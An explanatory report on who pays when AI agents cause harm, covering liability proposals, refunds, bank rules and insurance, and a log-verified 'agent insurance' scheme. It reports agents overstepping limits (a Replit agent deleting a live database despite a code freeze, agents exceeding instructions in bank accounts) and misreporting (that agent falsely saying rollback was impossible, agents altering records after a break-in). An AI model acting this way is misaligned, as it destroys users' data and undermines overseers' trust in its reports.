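Supporters of fault-based rules think negligence law can already achieve much of what new liability rules are meant to do. Legal scholar Ryan Calo argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that it can push companies to improve testing and controls, as it has in computer security. A participant in the LessWrong forum discussion *We should push for no fault liability* considers negligence the right framework for the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI would have to pay the damages anyway. Negligence law would plausibly make a company pay if it resumed its tests after warnings, but this is much less certain if a well-tested agent makes one rare mistake.

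The two sides also disagree about evidence. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when information about design and safety decisions stays inside a few companies. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts do not always need to look inside the system. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. The same inference is easy when an agent deletes a live database while repairing a login on a test site, but harder when deletion was part of the task. Even under strict liability, a stranger harmed by an agent would have to show whose agent had entered their systems.

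Strict liability could hurt small developers most. Suppose a small company's agent runs ten million sessions a year at 20 cents each, bringing in $2 million. If it deletes a database once in 100,000 sessions, and each deletion causes a $60,000 loss, full compensation would cost the company $6 million a year. Defenders of strict liability can answer that users already bear that $6 million, and that the company should charge 80 cents a session if customers find the agent worth it. That answer is persuasive when the failure rate is known, but when it isn't, a large company can survive a bad year that would close a small one, even if the small company's agent is no more dangerous. The ARCH Act avoids this problem by exempting companies below its computing threshold, whereas the AI LEAD Act is not limited to the largest developers.

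A company that runs its own model can monitor it and withdraw a faulty version, but one that has published the weights can do neither, so strict liability might lead developers to stop publishing weights. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, lists this as a downside and adds that AI companies might move into their customers' businesses. A developer that has to pay for what its customers' agents do may prefer to run the agents itself. Yet a person harmed by an open model has suffered no less, and whoever ran it may have no money to compensate them. The ARCH Act's limits of five years and foreseeable harm are a sensible compromise for catastrophes, but liability on those terms would be onerous for a small developer if a legislature extended it to every lost file.

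Isolated deletions by AI agents happen often enough to produce statistics, so insurers could spread their cost more easily than the cost of one flaw that affects thousands of customers at once. The Future of Life Institute itself says no insurer could absorb the losses from the worst failures, which weakens the claim that strict liability would guarantee victims a remedy.

The concern that users will become careless is the weakest argument for requiring fault, because strict liability can also take account of the victim's mistakes, as the Product Liability Directive does. The firm would have less reason to keep backups if the tool maker had to pay the whole $60,000, but a court could leave the firm with part of the loss that a backup would have prevented.

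Slabe suggests a middle course, although for criminal law. The prosecution would have to prove that a company's AI system caused serious harm, and the company could then avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions. He is sympathetic to Weil's proposal where the aim is compensation. He also points out that activities under strict liability, such as transporting nuclear waste, usually have narrow benefits. AI's benefits are much broader, so society would lose more if strict liability deterred careful companies.

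The same reversal of the burden of proof would suit civil claims over ordinary losses. The company has the test results and incident figures, so it is best placed to prove that it was careful. A careful small developer would not have to pay for every accident, and the hobbyist would not need to hire an expert to show what the tool maker should have done. The stranger would still get no compensation if the developer had been careful, which is a good reason to keep strict liability for intrusions on people who never agreed to any risk.

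### Would ordinary losses be covered?

The table shows how each proposal would probably treat the four claimants if it became law as written.

| Proposal | Hobbyist, $900 | Firm, $60,000 | Firm's customer, $8,000 | Stranger, $15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Liability Directive | Some help proving causation | The same, but contractual caps remain | Help only where national law compensates lost money | Help only where national law compensates lost money |
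| AI LEAD Act | Probably covered | Probably covered, if companies can sue | Possibly covered | Possibly covered |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Probably not a third party | Probably not a third party | Unclear | Probably covered, if the action was unintended |
| ARCH Act | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Institute's product liability bill | Covered if photos count as property | Covered if data counts as property | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
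| Illinois SB 3444 | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The AI LEAD Act is the only proposal with a good chance of getting the firm most of its $60,000. The firm would still have to prove a defect or persuade the court to infer one. It would also have to show that the defect, and not its own decision to go without a backup, was a sufficiently direct cause of the missed bookings. Its right to sue is uncertain too, because the sponsors presented the bill mainly as a remedy for individuals, particularly children harmed by chatbots.

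Legislators have reasons to leave ordinary losses out of new liability rules. A business can keep backups and negotiate its contracts, and a law limited to catastrophes is easier to pass because it affects only a few companies. But a small firm cannot negotiate the terms of a $200-a-month subscription, and its customer has no contract with the tool maker. Liability for ordinary losses would also give companies the most regular reason to improve, since data deletions happen often and a company can afford to pay for them.

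## Refunds, restoration and insurance

Because suing is often not worth the cost, many people harmed by an AI agent will get only what a company gives them voluntarily or what an insurer pays. A company that apologises may refund some of the customer's fees, but even a full year's fees would cover little of the loss. Insurance can pay far more, although many ordinary policies exclude lost data.

### What each remedy is worth to the firm

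A refund returns some or all of the price. A service credit reduces a future bill, so it is worthless to a customer who leaves. Restoration brings back what the agent destroyed, as Railway did for PocketOS. Compensation pays for the loss the agent caused.

The figures below assume that the firm's $40,000 of lost business built up evenly over 48 hours, and that the firm would otherwise have spent $20,000 restoring the database. The credit is 30% of a month's fee, a common level in cloud contracts.

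| Remedy | Calculation | Value to the firm | Share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service credit | 30% of $200 | $60 | 0.1% |
| Refund of one month's fees | 1 × $200 | $200 | 0.3% |
| Refund of a year's fees | 12 × $200 | $2,400 | 4% |
| Restoration after 30 hours | $20,000 plus 18 hours of business | $35,000 | 58% |
| Restoration after one hour | $20,000 plus 47 hours of business | $59,167 | 99% |
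| Compensation | The whole loss | $60,000 | 100% |

Each hour of delay costs the firm about $833, which is more than four months' fees. The firm should therefore ask the host for a restoration before it asks anyone for money. If the host has a copy, restoring it may cost very little.

The firm may not even get the $60 credit. Cloud contracts normally give credits when the host's service is unavailable, but they commonly exclude outages caused by the customer's own commands, and the host's system was working as designed when it deleted volume 71.

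A company may also require the firm to sign a release, which is a promise to claim nothing more, in return for payment. The firm should check whom the release covers. A liability cap may already limit the firm's claim against the tool maker to $2,400, but a broadly worded release could also end its claim against the host.

American companies risk less by offering money than by publishing a root-cause report. Federal Rule of Evidence 408 bars claimants from using a settlement offer to prove that a disputed claim is valid. The rule might not cover a promise that a chief executive posts online before anyone has made a claim.

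### Replit's promised refund

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. He had put the project under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to the live system, but the agent deleted the live database. Fortune reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

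The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not undo the deletion by rolling the database back to an earlier state. He recovered the data himself. A customer who believed the agent might have paid to rebuild a recoverable database. Trying the recovery tools or asking the company's staff first could avoid that expense.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He announced that Replit was automatically separating development databases from live ones and improving its rollback system. The company was also building a planning mode where users could discuss a project with the agent without risking their code. Separate databases would probably have prevented the loss, so that change is more useful to other customers than any refund.

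Masad also publicly promised Lemkin a refund, but Hua and colleagues point out that this depended entirely on Masad's goodwill. Lemkin had posted that he ran up $607.70 in charges in three and a half days, on top of a $25 monthly plan, so a refund of his fees would probably have been hundreds of dollars, or at most a few thousand. That may have been fair to Lemkin, who got his data back, but it would have done little for a business that had lost $60,000. A customer without Lemkin's audience also could not count on hearing from the chief executive.

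Anysphere offered refunds the same month, after a change in Cursor's pricing left some users with unexpected charges. A refund fully compensates a customer whose only loss is an overcharge, but not one whose files are gone.

Public cases are a poor guide to how often agent makers pay for damage, because settlements are often confidential and a support team can credit an account without announcing it.

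### When the agent has a bank login

An agent that can log in to a bank account can lose its user's money. On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase executives told investors that customers could be liable if an agent using their login details did something they did not want, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). The statement was a warning to customers not to expect the bank to pay, though it fell short of a rule that they always bear the loss.

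JPMorgan also refuses access when it detects an outside agent using a customer's credentials, according to a spokesperson quoted in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026). The bank still lets customers share account data through approved services.

Axios reported on 22 October that large American banks had found outside agents operating in customers' accounts, and that some appeared to have exceeded their instructions. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Axios reporter Madison Mills says in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that in many cases customers had given an agent their username and password, against the bank's terms.

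Other banks have taken similar positions. Bank of America is restricting agents while it works out who is liable for the payments they authorise (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). It also wants a person to approve any money leaving an account. In November, Citi changed its terms to treat everything an outside agent does as the customer's own act, even if somebody has hacked the agent, according to a Korean news report (송, 2026, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*). Wells Fargo followed days later, according to PYMNTS (2026, *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents*).

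American law favours banks more when an agent makes a mistake than when a criminal takes it over. The federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised transfer to $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning that someone has stolen their login details. The limit rises if they wait. But under the regulators' official interpretation, a customer who willingly gives someone those details is fully liable for that person's transfers, even ones that exceed what the customer allowed, until the customer tells the bank the person no longer has permission. The regulators had relatives and colleagues in mind, but a bank can argue that the same rule covers the company running an agent.

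Suppose the hobbyist asks an agent to pay a $90 bill and it pays $900. The hobbyist will probably have to recover the extra $810 from the recipient or the agent's maker. If a criminal hacks the agent and steals $900, the hobbyist can argue that the transfer was unauthorised. If a court agreed and the hobbyist had reported the theft the next day, the bank would owe $850. The Act bars banks from removing that protection in their terms, so Citi's clause on hacked agents may be partly unenforceable. But the Act covers only consumers' accounts, so the firm has to rely on its contract with the bank and on state law.

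California is examining whether large banks unfairly shift losses from AI agents to their customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Users can avoid most of the problem by giving an agent a view-only connection, which lets it read balances but not move money. The German bank Scalable Capital lets AI assistants place trades, but Hong reports that users have to approve each trade and that the assistants cannot make payments or withdrawals.

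### What a user's own insurance covers

The hobbyist's home insurance will probably not pay to recover the photos. The standard American homeowner's policy covers a computer but excludes the data stored on it. Some insurers sell cyber cover for households, but it usually covers only losses caused by an attack or malware. Here, the hobbyist's own agent deleted the photos while doing an assigned job.

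The firm may have several policies, and each treats the deletion differently. Many American insurers base their policies on forms drafted by ISO, a business of the data company Verisk. ISO's standard property form covers up to $2,500 a year for restoring electronic data, close to the $2,400 the firm could get from the tool maker. Even that coverage is doubtful, because the form excludes damage that results from an employee manipulating the computer system. The insurer could argue that the developer manipulated the system by starting the agent.

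General liability insurance covers claims that other people make against the firm. ISO's form states that "electronic data is not tangible property" and separately excludes damages arising from lost data. The policy would therefore not normally cover the customer's $8,000 claim, whether an AI agent, a person or a power cut destroyed the records.

Cyber insurance is more promising, since it commonly covers both restoring data and lost income. But some policies pay only after a security failure, such as an intrusion or malware. The insurer could deny that one occurred, because the agent was working for one of the firm's own developers and used a valid key. The firm needs cover for "system failure", which applies to unplanned outages without an attacker, and it should check that the definition includes accidental deletion. If the definition refers to "human error", the insurer may argue that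 an agent's error is not a human one.

Suppose the firm has this cover, with a $10,000 deductible and a 12-hour waiting period before lost income is covered. The waiting period excludes $10,000 of lost business, and the deductible removes another $10,000. The insurer pays the remaining $40,000, about 17 times the cap on the firm's claim against the tool maker. If the policy covers only losses caused by an attack, the firm gets nothing.

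An insurer that takes over its customer's claim is also bound by the contract's limits. The firm's insurer could pay out $40,000 but recover at most $2,400 from the tool maker. Customers who buy insurance therefore pay for much of the damage through their premiums, and the tool maker's incentive to prevent deletions barely changes.

The firm's customer could ask the firm to claim on its technology errors and omissions policy, which covers losses that a faulty technology service causes to clients. With a $10,000 deductible, the firm would pay the whole $8,000 itself. The policy would be more useful if ten customers claimed together.

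The stranger may do best under ordinary cyber insurance. Somebody else's agent entered its systems without permission, which fits the usual idea of a security failure. The insurer would probably pay the cost of the investigation above the deductible. With a $10,000 deductible, that would be $5,000 of the $15,000 cost.

### AI exclusions and policies for AI failures

In January 2026 ISO introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers can add to general liability policies. The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation arising out of generative AI. ISO's definition of generative AI includes systems that produce code, so it applies to coding agents.

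These exclusions change little for the firm, because the standard form already excluded lost data. They matter more to a company whose agent-written software controls physical equipment. If a coding agent introduced a fault into a warehouse's heating controls and the heater started a fire, general liability insurance would ordinarily cover the damage to a neighbour's building, but the broad exclusion could remove that cover.

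The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion for several kinds of professional and management insurance, including errors and omissions policies. It excludes claims arising from any use, deployment or development of AI. Where a policy says "arising out of", American courts often require only a loose connection. A software firm with this exclusion could lose cover for a customer's claim because a developer had used a coding agent on the product, even if the agent was only one of several causes.

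Many policies do not mention AI. This can help the customer, since courts usually interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer that wrote it. Explicit cover is safer, but the customer still has to check what it includes. Since 2024, the cyber insurer Coalition has offered wording that confirms cover for security failures caused through AI. That would help if an attacker hijacked an agent, but might not help if the agent deleted live data by mistake.

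Insurers also sell policies specifically for AI failures. The reinsurer Munich Re has backed AI companies' performance guarantees since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy in 2025 with insurers at Lloyd's of London to cover claims over AI tools that perform worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also launched in 2025, combines insurance for agents with an audit against its own safety standard. Most buyers are companies that make or deploy AI, so a person harmed by an agent benefits only if the insured company owes them something or has promised to pay.

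A policy that pays only when an agent performs worse than expected may also fail to cover rare accidents. If an agent wrongly deletes a database once in 100,000 sessions, both in testing and in use, it has performed as expected, and the insurer could refuse a claim over any single deletion. Users need a policy that covers such accidents even when the agent's overall performance hasn't worsened.

### How verifiable agent insurance works

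Hua and colleagues propose fixed payouts as part of a system they call verifiable agent insurance. It resembles a deposit more than ordinary insurance, because the money comes from the provider and no insurer spreads the risk among many customers.

Suppose the firm's tool maker promises that its agent will never delete a storage volume without a person's approval. The maker sets the payout at $2,000 and deposits $20,000.

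1. The provider writes the promise as a rule that software can check. In mathematical terms it is a function φ(T; θ), where T is the session's log and θ contains the settings, such as which tools can delete data. The same log and settings always give the same answer, "satisfied" or "violated".
2. The provider deposits the money with a smart contract, a program that holds and pays out funds on a blockchain. The blockchain is a shared public record that the provider cannot rewrite. It fixes the promise and the payout, so the provider would have to register a new promise to change either.
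3. During the session, the harness logs each tool call and approval. After each entry, it sends the user's software a signed fingerprint of the log. The full log stays with the provider because it may contain private data.
4. If the user thinks the agent broke the promise, they file a claim and put down a bond, a sum they lose if the claim fails. They normally have 30 days after the session's log closes.
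5. The provider has three days to send the log to an independent verifier. The verifier checks it against the fingerprints and runs the rule. If the log is missing or somebody has altered it, the user wins.
6. If the user wins, the smart contract pays the $2,000 and returns the bond. Otherwise the provider gets the bond.

The fingerprints make it hard to alter the log unnoticed. Each one combines the previous fingerprint with the new entry: h(n) = H(h(n−1), H(T(n))), where T(n) is entry n and H is a function whose output changes if its input changes at all. Editing the fifth entry would change the fifth fingerprint and every later one. The harness also sends a fingerprint for each tool call before the call runs, so the provider cannot carry out a deletion and then leave it out of the log.

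The firm's claim would depend on the wording of the promise. The system records who or what gave permission, and the firm's log shows that a classifier allowed the deletion without any person approving it. That would break a promise that required a person's approval, but it might not break one that required only "permission".

Hua and colleagues found that the system adds less than one cent in blockchain fees per session and less than 80 milliseconds of delay per tool call. They connected it to two agent harnesses, Hermes and OpenClaw, and tested 16 claims on a working blockchain.

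### How often it catches a violation

Hua and colleagues tested the rule checker on recorded sessions from three benchmarks. They also measured the effect of structured records, which list approvals and other security details as separate entries.

| Test | Violations | Caught with original records | Caught with structured records | False alarms with structured records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: attackers try to hijack an agent | 427 | 93% | Not retested | 16 of 194 |
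| τ³-bench: customer service under company rules | 274 | 18% | 60% | 1 of 53 |
| ClawsBench: office tasks | 8 | 38% | 38% | 5 of 51 |
| All three | 709 | 63.6% | 79.8% | 22 of 298 (7.4%) |

The combined rates are too optimistic for a business like the firm. Successful attacks from AgentDojo make up 60% of the violations, and the rules for AgentDojo are built around lists of permitted recipients, which are easy to check. Most recorded harm from agents involves no attacker. The customer service test is closer to those cases, and in that test the checker caught fewer than one violation in five before the records improved and three in five afterwards.

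The answers treated as correct were also uncertain. For the customer service and office tests, a majority vote of three language models determined whether each session contained a violation. When two people checked 30 sessions from each test, the vote matched their judgment in 27 customer service sessions and 24 office sessions. The office test contained only eight violations, so its 38% figure is very imprecise.

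In one false alarm, a user asked an agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address in the request. The checker flagged the email because her address was not on the formal list of permitted recipients. Missing structured information caused 15 of the 22 false alarms, and ambiguous rules caused the other seven.

False alarms could be expensive because the verifier's program determines whether the provider pays. If the 7.4% rate held in ordinary use, users could claim successfully for 74 of every 1,000 harmless sessions. If all 74 were claimed at $2,000 each, the provider would owe $148,000 although its agent had done nothing wrong. Most users would never check, but someone with a copy of the rule and their own log could search for such sessions. The bond would not deter them, because they would know before claiming that the claim would succeed.

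### What a fixed payout leaves out

The system covers only rules that software can check objectively. It can detect a payment above a set limit, but it cannot determine whether an agent wrote careless code or a defamatory article. Hua and colleagues therefore conclude that the system could not be used to judge the coding agent that published an attack on a programmer.

Terminal commands pose a more practical problem for coding agents, because the log shows the text of a command but may not show what it did. In July 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Shumer reported that an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac after getting the location of his home folder wrong. A promise could require him to approve that exact command, but the checker could not tell from its text which files it would delete. If he had approved it without spotting the error, he would have had no claim.

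Hua and colleagues assume that the provider installs the recording software correctly, that the agent cannot bypass it or invent approvals, and that the verifier is honest. The assumption about the agent is hard to meet, since investigators found agents altering records after the Hugging Face break-in. The system also does not cover work that an agent passes to another agent that lacks the recording software.

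Paying every user the same amount also suits some much better than others. The $2,000 would be more than twice the hobbyist's loss, but only 3.3% of the firm's. Raising it to $60,000 would fully compensate the firm, but give a hobbyist a strong reason to provoke a violation. Hua and colleagues accept that users can deliberately trick an agent into breaking a promise and still get paid, because they think an agent should follow its rules whatever the user does. A provider could offer larger payouts to customers who pay more, as insurers do, but Hua and colleagues have not worked out how to price them.

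The deposit can also run out. If a faulty update made the agent delete volumes at 500 firms, the $20,000 would cover only the first ten claims, and the other 490 firms would wait until somebody added money. A dishonest provider could trigger violations in its own sessions and claim the deposit back before its customers did. Customers can check the balance before each session, but the money may be gone by the time they file a claim.

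Only a registered party to the session can claim, so a firm's customer or a stranger harmed by the agent cannot. The provider could separately promise that its agent will not contact unapproved servers, but if the agent broke into one, the payment would still go to the agent's user rather than to the victim.

A promise to repair the damage could be worth more to the firm than any affordable payout. Hua and colleagues describe a similar project called Recourse, in which providers also put down deposits but must specify in advance how they would undo a harmful action. Restoring the database within an hour would save the firm $59,167, whereas the payout would be $2,000. But Recourse needs separate repair instructions for each tool, and its developers have tested it only on artificial data and deliberately introduced failures.
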